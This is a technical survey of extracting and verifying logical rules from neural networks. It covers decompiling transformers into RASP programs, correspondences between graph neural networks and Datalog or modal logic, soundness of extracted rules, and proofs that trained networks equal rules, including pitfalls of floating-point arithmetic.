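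The translations in the proofs are of little use to a reader. With hard attention and two symbols, a position can have at most six different values after the first layer, because it combines its own symbol with either one other symbol or nothing. This maximum rises to 42 after the second layer, 1,806 after the third and 3.3 million after the fourth, and the program must distinguish all of these values. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) add in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that such translations usually produce a formula for each dimension of the network's internal vectors, and single dimensions generally have no clear meaning.

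### From programs to transformers

B-RASP is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). RASP has three main operations. "Select" determines which positions attend to which, "aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions, and elementwise operations correspond to a transformer's feedforward layers. For example, to test whether most symbols in a string are a's, a program selects every position, averages a variable that is 1 for a and 0 for b, and checks whether the result exceeds ½. For aab, the average is ⅔. One can tell from a program how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it.

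*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Like the networks that McCulloch, Pitts and Kleene designed, a compiled transformer matches its rules by construction. This makes it a good test case for interpretability tools, since researchers already know what the tools should find.

Compiled transformers are not very realistic, however. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need. Tracr's developers doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

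### Recovering programs from trained transformers

One way to get a program from training is to restrict the transformer beforehand. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) gives each variable its own separate part of the internal vectors. Each standard attention head reads one variable at the current position, one at the positions it might attend to, and one to copy. A table of learned rules determines which values of the first two match, and the head attends to the nearest matching position.

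Gradient descent can't directly optimize discrete choices, so during training Friedman and colleagues sample them from probability distributions that gradually sharpen. After training, they keep the most likely choices and convert the model into a Python program that computes the same function. They report that these models perform about as well as standard transformers of comparable size.

One of their models reads letters, each followed by a digit, and has to recall which digit followed a given letter earlier. Its first head copies the previous symbol to each position, and its second head finds a digit whose previous symbol was that letter. This two-step pattern, which researchers call an induction head, also occurs in ordinary language models.

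The program shows that the first head has learned a table for positions 0 to 9 rather than the general rule "look one position back". The table has an exception at position 9, which looks at position 0. The translation is exact, but it covers only inputs of limited length and doesn't specify what to do at position 10.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, restrict the transformer even more but extract the program differently. Every internal variable is a single number, and each small feedforward module usually takes two of them as input. The researchers test whether each attention head always attends a fixed distance back or to the largest or smallest recent value. They treat heads that do neither as noise and discard them. For each feedforward module, they search for a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. The resulting programs are short, and on tasks with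 whole numbers the method performs about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks. But because the researchers fit each part to validation data, the program only approximates the model.

Huang and colleagues study small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrite the whole model as a program in a dialect called D-RASP, with a variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The program is exactly equivalent to the model if layer normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal vectors, can be replaced with a linear operation. However, the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer model produces 56 lines and a four-layer model produces 16,201,616.

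The second step removes every part that hardly affects the output, and replaces learned matrices with simple standard ones where possible. Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrink to the same three lines, which count the symbols and output the most common one. After this step, a program is no longer exactly equal to the model. Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the model's answers on at least 90% of random inputs with up to 150 symbols. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position that mattered in training, so this measure is stricter than agreement on single symbols.

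All the models trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and success depended on whether they also coped with longer ones:

| | Tasks where models coped with longer inputs | Programs recovered | Tasks where they did not | Programs recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This fits a conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues suggest that the remaining models have no short program to find. That may be right, but the method also failed on five models that did generalise, so it can fail for other reasons too. In one of the five, the linear replacement for layer normalisation did not work.

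One recovered program, four lines long, handles brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. The first line computes the shares of a's, b's and start markers in the string so far, and the second uses these shares to determine which symbols may come next. The start marker appears only once, so its share is that of a single symbol and serves as the unit for comparing the other two. Another a is allowed if the a's outnumber the b's by fewer than four, a b is allowed if there are more a's than b's, and the string may end if the two are equal.

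Li and Cotterell's theorem implies that a transformer without position embeddings cannot recognise this language at every length if its precision is fixed. The recovered program suggests that this is because its unit of measurement, 1/n for a string of n symbols, eventually rounds to 0 as n grows. At 150 symbols the unit is still large enough to use. The program does not fully explain the model, because its second line is still a learned function that matched none of the standard operations. Huang and colleagues illustrate that function's rule with only eleven sample inputs.

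## Graph neural networks and logical rules since 2020

Many data sets are graphs, which are nodes connected by edges. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are people, places or other things, and each edge is a fact relating two of them. Graphs, like sequences, can be of any size, but they have no first or last node, and a node can have any number of neighbours. Rules for graph neural networks therefore contain variables that can stand for any node.

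### Message passing and Datalog

Take three people and three facts:

contact(Ann, Ben)

contact(Ben, Cat)

exposed(Cat)

In the graph, each person is a node, each contact is an edge, and a node starts with the number 1 if the person is exposed and 0 otherwise. A graph neural network updates all nodes at once, layer by layer. In each layer, a node combines its own values v with an aggregate of its neighbours' values, such as their sum, maximum or mean:

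new v = f(A·v + B·(aggregate of neighbours' values) + b)

This is called message passing. The weights A and B, the bias b and the activation function f are the same for every node, so one network can process graphs of any size. If there are several kinds of edge, each kind has its own B. After the last layer, a threshold turns the values into labels.

Datalog is a language for rules with variables, such as

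exposed(x) ← contact(x, y) and exposed(y)

To apply this rule for one round, one finds every way of replacing x and y with names that turns both conditions into known facts, and derives the conclusion each time. Here only x = Ben and y = Cat will do, so the rule derives exposed(Ben). A one-layer network that adds up the contacts' values and applies a threshold of 1 gives the same result:

| Person | Starting value | Sum over contacts | New label |
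| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cat loses her label because the rule does not derive it again. If the network also adds each node's own value, Cat keeps it, which corresponds to the extra rule "exposed(x) ← exposed(x)". A second layer of this kind labels Ann too, which corresponds to "exposed(x) ← contact(x, y) and contact(y, z) and exposed(z)".

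Datalog programs normally run in rounds until they derive nothing new, so the original rule would eventually label everyone linked to Cat by a chain of contacts of any length. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this, so researchers compare it with a single round. The networks Hölldobler and Kalinke built for logic programs in 1994 also computed one round, but they needed a unit for every fact.

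### Graph networks and modal logic

In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) compared message-passing networks with graded modal logic. Formulas in this logic use "not" and "and" to combine statements about a node's colour with statements of the form "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", as in "x is red and at least two of its neighbours are blue".

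Every such formula has an equivalent network. For each node and each part of the formula, the network stores 1 if that part is true of the node and 0 if it is false. To evaluate "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", it adds up the neighbours' numbers for φ, subtracts N − 1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

The other direction holds only for properties that first-order logic can express, using "for every node" and "there is a node". If a message-passing network computes such a property, graded modal logic can express it too, whatever aggregation and activation functions the network uses. But many networks compute properties outside first-order logic. For example, a network that adds 1 for each blue neighbour and subtracts 1 for each red one can test whether a node has more blue neighbours than red ones, which no first-order formula can express. The theorem doesn't apply to such networks,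 and it doesn't provide a way to test whether it applies to a given trained network.

Later work closes this gap by either restricting the networks or extending the logic. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) shows that networks with bounded aggregation are equivalent to fragments of first-order logic. *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (2023) presents an extended logic that can represent a class of networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' values. According to *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026), adding simple arithmetic to the logic has led to complete one-to-one correspondences.

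Message-passing networks are also limited by distance. None can compute "x is red and there is a blue node somewhere in the graph", because the blue node may be too far from x or not connected to it at all. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on this property using line-shaped graphs, and a seven-layer network reached only 89% accuracy on test graphs. A one-layer network with a readout, an extra aggregate over all nodes in the graph, was always correct.

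Barceló et al. (2020) proved that graph neural networks with readouts can express every formula of C2, a first-order logic that allows counting but only two variables, and asked whether C2 covers all the first-order properties such networks can express. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) showed that it does not. In *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, Funk and Kojelis (2026) showed that C2 does capture exactly these properties if either the aggregation over neighbours or the number of neighbours per node is limited.

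### Networks equal to one round of Datalog

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, proved an equality that covers every network in a class, with no exception for properties outside first-order logic. The networks have to meet four conditions:

- no weight in A or B is negative, although biases may be
- each layer aggregates by taking the maximum, the sum, or the sum of the k largest values
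- the activation function never decreases, is never negative and has no upper limit, as with ReLU
- a threshold on each final value determines the label

On every data set, each such network gives the same output as one round of some Datalog program. The program's rules may contain inequalities such as y₁ ≠ y₂, which allow them to count.

The ban on negative weights makes the network monotonic, so adding facts to the data cannot remove a prediction. Datalog without "not" has the same property, since a rule whose conditions are met still applies when there are more facts. If a network instead gives exposed contacts a weight of 1 and vaccinated contacts a weight of −1, a new fact about a vaccinated contact can cancel a prediction, which no Datalog program without "not" can reproduce.

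Monotonicity also lets us check a rule with finitely many runs of the network. Each run uses a small data set that contains only the rule's conditions, with names in place of the variables. If the network derives the conclusion there, it also derives it in any larger data set that contains the same pattern. The runs must include the cases where two variables stand for the same individual, unless the rule requires them to differ.

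Sums seem to be a problem, because a node can have any number of neighbours but a rule has a fixed number of variables. Take a one-layer network that gives each exposed contact a weight of 0.4 and has a threshold of 1. Two exposed contacts add up to 0.8 and three to 1.2. Once there are three, further contacts cannot change the label, so the network equals the rule

exposed(x) ← contact(x, y₁) and contact(x, y₂) and contact(x, y₃) and exposed(y₁) and exposed(y₂) and exposed(y₃) and y₁, y₂, y₃ all different

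In deeper networks, the neighbours' values can be fractions or very large numbers. But they all come from zeros and ones through finitely many non-negative weights, so only finitely many possible values lie below any given limit. There is therefore a smallest non-zero value ε. If w is the smallest non-zero weight, b the smallest bias and β a sum that is large enough to reach the threshold, then at most

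(β − b) / (wε), rounded up

non-zero neighbours are needed. In the example this is 1/0.4, rounded up to 3. Tena Cucala and colleagues call this number the layer's capacity and calculate it backwards from the last layer. Ignoring further neighbours may lower a node's values, but only when what remains is already enough to secure the final label. A sigmoid would break the argument, because it squeezes infinitely many different sums into values below 1.

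The program then consists of every rule up to a certain size that passes the check. The rules' conditions reach as many steps from x as the network has layers, and the capacity limits how many branches they have at each step. For a two-layer network with maximum aggregation, one kind of edge, two possible labels and two hidden units, the bounds in the theorem allow about 2.5 million candidate sets of conditions. If the network uses sums and has a capacity of 3, there are more than 10²⁷, even without inequalities. Many of these rules are redundant, and the two-layer network for Ann, Ben and Cat needs only three. Tena Cucala and colleagues present their result as proof that extraction is possible in principle, and leave a practical method to later work.

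They prove the converse only for networks that use the maximum in every layer. Each of these networks is equivalent to a program with tree-like rules and no inequalities, and each such program has an equivalent network. In a tree-like rule, the conditions branch out from x and never rejoin. The triangle rule "contact(x, y) and contact(y, z) and contact(z, x)" is not tree-like, and no message-passing network can match it. Suppose three people form a ring in which each has the next as a contact, and six others form a larger ring. Every person has exactly one contact, so without labels to tell them apart, all nine have the same values in every layer, even though the rule holds only for the three in the smaller ring.

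The rules for networks that take a maximum need no inequalities, because the maximum is the same for one exposed contact as for two. Networks that use sums can count, but the construction that turns rules into a network needs a number that is exactly 1 whenever a condition is true, and a sum over several neighbours can exceed 1. The 2023 paper left open which programs with inequalities have an equivalent network.

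Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, show that networks whose positive answers stay positive when nodes and edges are added correspond to graded modal logic without negation, whatever their architecture. If the answers also stay positive when nodes are merged, the corresponding logic cannot express counting either.

### Rules from differentiable rule learners

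Some models are supposed to produce rules as part of their training. Neural-LP, an influential example from 2017, learns weights for chain rules such as

linked(x, z) ← contact(x, y) and contact(y, z)

and predicts a fact if the weights of all the matching rules add up to more than a threshold. An extraction procedure then lists the rules whose own weight exceeds a second threshold. People often said that these rules explain the model, but Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, showed in 2022 that the two can disagree in both directions. Rules can be unsound, deriving facts that the model does not predict, or incomplete, failing to derive facts that it does predict. A set of rules equals the model only if it is both sound and complete.

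Suppose the chain rule above has a weight of 0.5 and the model's threshold is 0.75. If Ann is linked to Dan only through Ben, the total is 0.5 and the model predicts nothing. If she is also linked to him through Cat, the rule matches twice, the total is 1, and the model predicts linked(Ann, Dan). The rule set is therefore unsound in the first case if it includes the chain rule, and incomplete in the second if it doesn't.

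No set of ordinary Datalog rules, meaning rules without inequalities, can match the model on both data sets. Renaming Cat to Ben turns the second data set into the first. Any such rules that derive linked(Ann, Dan) from the second data set therefore also derive it from the first, but the model derives it only from the second.

If the extraction threshold is at least as high as the model's threshold, the extracted rules are guaranteed to be sound, but they can be very incomplete. On benchmarks from the knowledge graphs Freebase and NELL, the sound rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predictions, and on WordNet, a database of words, they typically derived 5% to 30%. The proposed remedy replaces the model's sums with maximums, so that a second match adds nothing. The extracted rules are then sound and complete, and the modified models performed about as well as the originals.

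In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in DRUM, a successor to Neural-LP. The rules usually extracted from DRUM covered less than 7% of its predictions. Wang and colleagues extract an exact set by adding inequalities, so that a rule can require two or more different matches. Finitely many rules are enough because, much as with capacities, matches beyond a certain number make no difference.

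However, the algorithm has to try every combination of match counts. With nine relations, each usable in both directions, there are 342 chains of one or two steps. Even if the algorithm never had to count past one match per chain, there would be 2³⁴², or about 10¹⁰³, combinations. Wang and colleagues therefore offer two options that need less computation. One produces sound rules that cover all the model's predictions on a given data set, which took less than three minutes on each benchmark. The other uses maximums again, and its effect on performance varied widely. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 85.4% to 31.9% on one NELL benchmark but rose from 89.4% to 93.1% on a data set of family relations.

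### Trained networks without sound rules

Ordinary graph networks have no built-in rules to compare them with. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) looked for rules in a popular type of network for predicting missing facts in knowledge graphs. The networks had two layers, summed values from neighbouring nodes and could have negative weights. Some of the training data came from known rules, such as "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)", so they knew which rules a network should learn from it.

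A predicate can be proved to have no sound rules by showing that the value the network computes for it can be lowered without limit. Suppose a network gives exposed contacts a weight of 1 and vaccinated contacts a weight of −0.01, with a threshold of 0.5. The rule "anyone with an exposed contact is exposed" fails for a person with one exposed contact and 51 vaccinated ones, because the total is 0.49. Adding conditions to the rule doesn't make it sound, because enough vaccinated contacts will outweigh whatever the conditions contribute.

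After ordinary training, every output of every network had this weakness, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of them. One of the networks was 99.66% accurate on data in which most correct answers followed from simple rules. Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is doubtful evidence that a network has learned the rules behind the data.

Soundness is a very strict test here because it covers every possible data set. In the example, the rule is exactly right as long as nobody has more than 50 vaccinated contacts. The theorem proves that counterexamples exist, but not that they would ever occur in practice. The paper suggests studying more relaxed definitions.

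Their simplest remedy is to set all negative weights to zero after each training step, which makes the network monotonic. When all the rules behind the data were monotonic, this did little or no harm to accuracy. On one WordNet data set, accuracy fell from 98.87% to 98.75%, and all the original rules became sound. On a similar Freebase data set, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.5%, but only 54% of the rules were sound.

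The cost is much higher if the data contain exceptions, as in "if R(x, y) and not S(y, z), then T(x, y)". For such data, Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise that sets small weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs are monotonic:

| Monotonic outputs required | Accuracy | Original monotonic rules that are sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none (ordinary training) | 89.0% | 0% |
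| more than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| more than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| more than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| all | 66.9% | 52% |

The first step loses almost ten percentage points and recovers none of the original rules, although the networks learn hundreds of other sound rules.

### Averaging over neighbours

Many graph neural networks average the features of a node's neighbours instead of summing them. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that non-negative weights do not guarantee that such a network has an equivalent rule-based program. For example, the network can test whether at least half of a person's contacts are exposed, which first-order logic cannot express.

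Sound rules can still exist, but the monotonic ones that Morris and Horrocks study are very simple. Suppose the rule "anyone with at least three exposed contacts is exposed" is sound for such a network. Adding a million unexposed contacts cannot change the prediction, but it brings the mean close to 0. The network must therefore give the same label to someone with a single unexposed contact, so "anyone with a contact is exposed" is also sound. Every sound monotonic rule of the kind they study follows from sound rules that use only the node's own labels and which kinds of edge it has. Each of these simpler rules can be checked by running the network on a data set with two nodes.

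Some of the simple rules were strange. On a data set about universities, the networks were 91.5% accurate but had an average of two sound rules without any conditions, such as "everything is a publication". Publications in this data set have no incoming edges, so the network has no information from neighbours to aggregate for them. A network without negative weights that labels publications correctly without this information must also label everything else a publication.

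On another data set, built with rules of the form "if R(x, y), then R(y, x)", the mean networks were 100% accurate but had almost no sound monotonic rules. Morris and colleagues had found that all of these rules were sound for sum networks with non-negative weights. Morris and Horrocks suggest that sums or maximums may be better when people need provably sound rules.

### Explaining a prediction with sound rules

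A graph neural network that uses mean aggregation may have no equivalent program, but there is a sound rule for each of its predictions. Morris and Horrocks construct this rule by describing everything within the network's reach of the node, including labels, neighbours and neighbours' neighbours, and by limiting the number of neighbours so that extra ones cannot change the mean. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, but they were rarely needed because simple rules explained all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

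Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of soundness with a medical example. A model predicts that Alice has flu. She has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The rule "a patient has any disease that their symptoms indicate" would explain the prediction, but it also implies that Alice has tuberculosis, which the model does not predict. A sound rule might also require that the patient has been in contact with someone who has the disease. A doctor can then be certain that the model makes the same prediction for every patient who meets these conditions, and can judge whether it should.

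If the rules are sound but incomplete, the doctor cannot rule out a flu prediction just because no rule applies, since the model may still predict flu for reasons the rules don't cover. The share of predictions the rules cover also matters, because even an empty list of rules is sound for every model. Neither problem arises for the circuits that Hara and Watanabe proved equal to relational formulas in November 2026, because the formulas are sound and complete.

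Even a sound rule can suggest the wrong reason for a network's output, because adding conditions to a sound rule leaves it sound. If a network labels everything a publication, the rule "anything with an author is a publication" is sound for it. A reader would think the network had learned something sensible about authors, and would need to see the shorter rule, "everything is a publication", to realize that it had not.

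## Proving that a particular trained network equals a rule

A proof that a trained network equals a rule has to cover infinitely many inputs in finitely many steps. Hara and Watanabe sort all possible inputs into a few cases. For each case, they use the network's weights to calculate an interval that contains each internal value. If the intervals determine the output in every case, the cases with a positive output together form a formula that equals the network. A second program then tries to prove this formula equivalent to the rule the network was supposed to learn.

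### From weights to a formula

The network that decides whether a person in a family tree has a father is a convenient example because few of its weights affect the answer. It keeps four numbers for each person, each 1 or −1 depending on the sign of a weighted sum. At the start, these sums lie between 7.9 and 9.3 for every person in every family tree, so all four numbers are 1.

To look for a father, the network calculates

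ReLU(F(x, y)·σ(4) − ½)

for every person y and takes the largest result, where F(x, y) is 1 if y is the father of x and 0 otherwise. Since σ(4) is about 0.982, the largest result is 0.482 if x has a father and 0 if not. There are infinitely many family trees, but only these two cases matter from here on. The network calculates four new sums, keeps only their signs, and combines the signs into a final value:

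| | No father | Father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sum | 7.64 | 7.73 |
| Second sum | 3.60 | 5.92 |
| Third sum | 0.0047 | −8.01 |
| Fourth sum | 0.15 | −7.12 |
| Signs | +, +, +, + | +, +, −, − |
| Final value | −8.44 | 15.39 |

The program works with narrow intervals around these values. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so each interval must contain the exact value. None of the intervals contains zero, so every sign is certain, and the formula is "there is a y who is the father of x". If a final interval had contained zero, the program would have stopped without a result.

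Proofs for networks that count neighbours need more cases. Each neighbour that meets the condition contributes 0.482, and the network caps the total at 8. Seventeen contributions exceed the cap, so the proof can treat each count from 0 to 16 separately and all counts of 17 or more as a single case.

The comparison between the formula and the target must also cover structures of every size. One network decides whether a path of one to six edges leads from x to y, using two earlier networks for paths of up to two and up to four edges. In the target rule, a longer path consists of up to four edges followed by up to two, but the network learned a rule with up to two edges followed by up to four.

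As with the monotonic graph networks, checking small structures is enough, because deleting edges cannot make the target true. If any graph satisfied the learned formula but not the target, the path that makes the formula true would itself be a counterexample, with at most seven vertices. A program can check all graphs of that size or smaller, then repeat the search with the two formulas swapped. The argument fails if the target formula contains a negated relation such as "there is no edge from x to y", because deleting edges can make that true.

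### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm proves that checking a rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the activation pattern of an input that breaks the rule, together with a list of the rule's conditions that the input meets. The network is linear once the pattern is fixed, so standard methods for systems of linear inequalities can quickly confirm that such an input exists.

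"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP. To show this, Wurm turns a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or not b or c" into a network. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network can output 1 if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and otherwise its output stays below 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore sound exactly when the formula has no solution. Unless P equals NP, no method can check every rule against every network quickly.

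The same result holds for networks of threshold units whose inputs are 0 or 1, and for monotonicity rules, such as "raising these inputs never moves a case out of class 1". The only easy problems Wurm considers are deciding whether a set of monotonicity rules is free of contradictions and whether it determines the network's function completely. Every constant function obeys every such rule, so the rules never contradict each other and never determine the function completely.

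Individual checks can still be easy. If a rule's condition fixes the state of every ReLU unit, the check reduces to one system of linear inequalities. A binary network is also easy to compare with a rule once it has been compiled into an ordered decision diagram. In general, the difficulty comes from the number of activation patterns that a rule leaves open.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that looks for conditions on the units of one layer that imply a certain label, then passes the most widely applicable rule to a solver. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule was easy to prove because it concerns the last layer, which has one unit for each of the ten digits. It requires the unit for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the others to be at most 1,778.3, so the label 5 follows almost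 immediately.

For a rule for the digit 2 that refers to an earlier layer with 32 units, the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits in 20 minutes and ran out of time on the remaining three. Each attempted proof covers only a box around the training images that match the rule. Even a complete proof would be one-way, since the rule doesn't determine what the network does with images that fail its conditions.

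### Fourteen tasks about families and graphs

Hara and Watanabe tried to prove full equality on 14 tasks. Ten primary tasks come from an earlier benchmark, and four auxiliary ones supply relations for later networks to use as inputs. For each task they trained networks from ten random starting points, on structures with 10 to 40 people or vertices, and checked up to seven versions of each. They proved 74 of the 100 primary attempts and 22 of the 40 auxiliary ones equal to the target on every structure in the domain:

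| Task | Proved equal | Proved different | Undecided | No validation or test errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six easiest tasks together | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Grandparent | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Exactly one outgoing edge | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Uncle | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Path of up to six edges | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
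| Sister (auxiliary) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Brother (auxiliary) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 18 | 26 | 108 |

Of the 108 attempts with no validation or test errors, 12 remained unproved. Two of these are the networks from the first section that fail only when every vertex is red. Testing was very unlikely to reveal this failure, because each vertex in the data is red with probability ¼, so only about one in a million ten-vertex graphs is entirely red. The chance that any of the 256 ten-vertex graphs used for validation and testing was entirely red is about 1 in 4,000, and the chance is far smaller for larger graphs. The extracted formulas do include the extra condition.

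A third network among the 12 turned out to be correct. Its formula had five branches that depended on how many vertices are identical to x. Exactly one vertex is always identical to x, so four of the branches never apply, but the checker had not simplified them away. The other nine networks remain undecided.

A high score can also come from unbalanced data. The ten networks for paths of up to six edges gave the right answer for 97.56% of test pairs, but only two of them equal the rule. In the test graphs with 500 vertices, every pair had such a path, so a network that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on those graphs.

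All 26 undecided attempts produced a formula but failed at the comparison. In 14 of them, the formula contained a negated relation, which the checker does not handle. For example, one network for grandparents produced a long formula that simplifies to "x is not a parent of y". This is clearly wrong, but the checker returned no verdict.

The raw formulas can be hard to read even when the proof succeeds. For the task "x has an edge to a red vertex", the ten networks produced formulas ranging from 34 to 355,428 characters, all of which simplify to the same 34-character formula.

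Hara and Watanabe designed their networks for this kind of proof. Each network had 12 hidden units and states of only 1 or −1, and training included a step that removes connections and a penalty on sums too close to zero. They also chose which earlier relations each network could use. Their results therefore do not show that ordinary networks are this easy to prove equal to rules.

Their checker already contained the target rule and determined when training could stop. The experiment therefore shows that training can find weights that implement a known rule exactly, but not that the method can discover an unknown rule. The extraction step does not use the target, so without one it would still produce a formula equal to the network, but a person would have to judge whether that formula is the right one.

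### What weaker checks accept

Often the target rule is unknown, and a network can only be checked against some properties the rule should have or a few worked examples. In a separate experiment with 160 training runs, Hara and Watanabe compared such checks with an exact one. The networks had to learn either to reverse edges ("there is an edge from y to x") or to ignore their direction ("there is an edge between x and y"). Each network's initial training data was a single random graph with three vertices, so many wrong rules fitted it.

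Three kinds of check decided whether to accept a network. The exact check tested whether its formula was equivalent to the target. The property check tested only whether adding edges could ever turn a "yes" into a "no" and, for the second task, whether swapping x and y could change the answer. The finite check compared the network with the right answers on eight fixed graphs of four vertices. With counterexamples fed back into training, ten runs of each kind gave these results:

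| Check | Reversal: accepted | Reversal: correct | Either direction: accepted | Either direction: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Properties only | 10 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Eight graphs | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The property check accepted eight wrong rules out of ten on the second task. This is unsurprising, because even the rule "always answer yes" has both properties.

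The exact check took little computation in this experiment because the networks' formulas depend on only four facts: whether there is an edge from x to y, whether there is one from y to x, whether x is red, and whether y is red. Checking all 16 combinations of these facts is therefore enough to prove equality for graphs of every size. The two wrong rules that passed the finite check must differ from the target on a combination that none of the eight graphs contains.

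On the second task, the finite check led to seven correct networks and the exact check led to five, probably because the finite check's counterexamples happened to be more useful for training. An exact check guarantees that the accepted networks are correct, but it does not guarantee that there will be many of them.

### From exact arithmetic to a running program

These proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but on a computer even the order of addition can change the result, as it did for the AND unit, and the difference need not be tiny. For example, the common 64-bit floating-point format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so a program that adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ from left to right rounds the first sum to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1.

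A large network adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the hardware and software and may vary between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier's result can be correct for a network in exact arithmetic but wrong for the same network as it runs on a computer, even if the network only computes a sum. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the proof would still be about a different function from the one the computer evaluates.

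The discrepancy also occurs in trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) show that verifiers that ignore rounding can certify properties that the running program lacks. They also find that different implementations of the same network make different rounding errors, so a proof that covers one may not cover another.

Whether a proof still holds after rounding depends on its margins. In the network that looks for fathers, the third sum is only 0.0047 for a person without a father. If it fell below zero, the final value would change from −8.44 to 1.14, and the network would wrongly report a father. In 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors in this sum are thousands of times smaller than 0.0047, so one could probably extend the proof to the running program.

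But programs often use 16-bit numbers to save memory. In the bfloat16 format, two weights that feed the third sum, −4.6449 and 1.5266, become −4.65625 and 1.5234375. Even if everything else stays exact, the sum drops to about −0.0013, and the network outputs that everyone has a father. Before rounding, this sum had the smallest margin, even though the final value one step later, −8.44, was far from zero.

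One remedy is to include the rounding errors in the proof, as the earlier calculation for the parity network with H = 8 did. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantized networks, which can avoid floating-point numbers altogether. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order if they stay within the range the computer can store.

### Guarantees when equality fails

If a network does not equal a rule, a proof can still bound how often the two disagree. For example, we can compare the AND unit with the rule "both inputs exceed 0.5" on the unit square by dividing the square into 100 boxes with sides of 0.1. Interval arithmetic shows that the unit and the rule agree throughout 85 boxes and disagree throughout 10, and it leaves 5 undecided. They therefore disagree on between 10% and 15% of the square. With 10,000 boxes, the range narrows to between 12.25% and 12.75%, and the true value is 12.5%.

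This bound doesn't depend on a random sample, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong, as it can a fidelity score from random tests. But dividing each input's range into ten parts produces 10 billion boxes for a network with ten inputs, so larger networks need shorter proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shortens them by using knowledge of how the network works.

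In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A network's fidelity to the rule "output the largest number" is the share of the 16.8 million possible inputs it gets right. The average is 99.92%, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

Running a network on all inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues compare this with proofs that use more and more of the network's structure:

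| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

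The shortest of the three proofs relies on how the network finds the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output. The trained weights follow this pattern only roughly, and the proof has to assume the worst case for every deviation.

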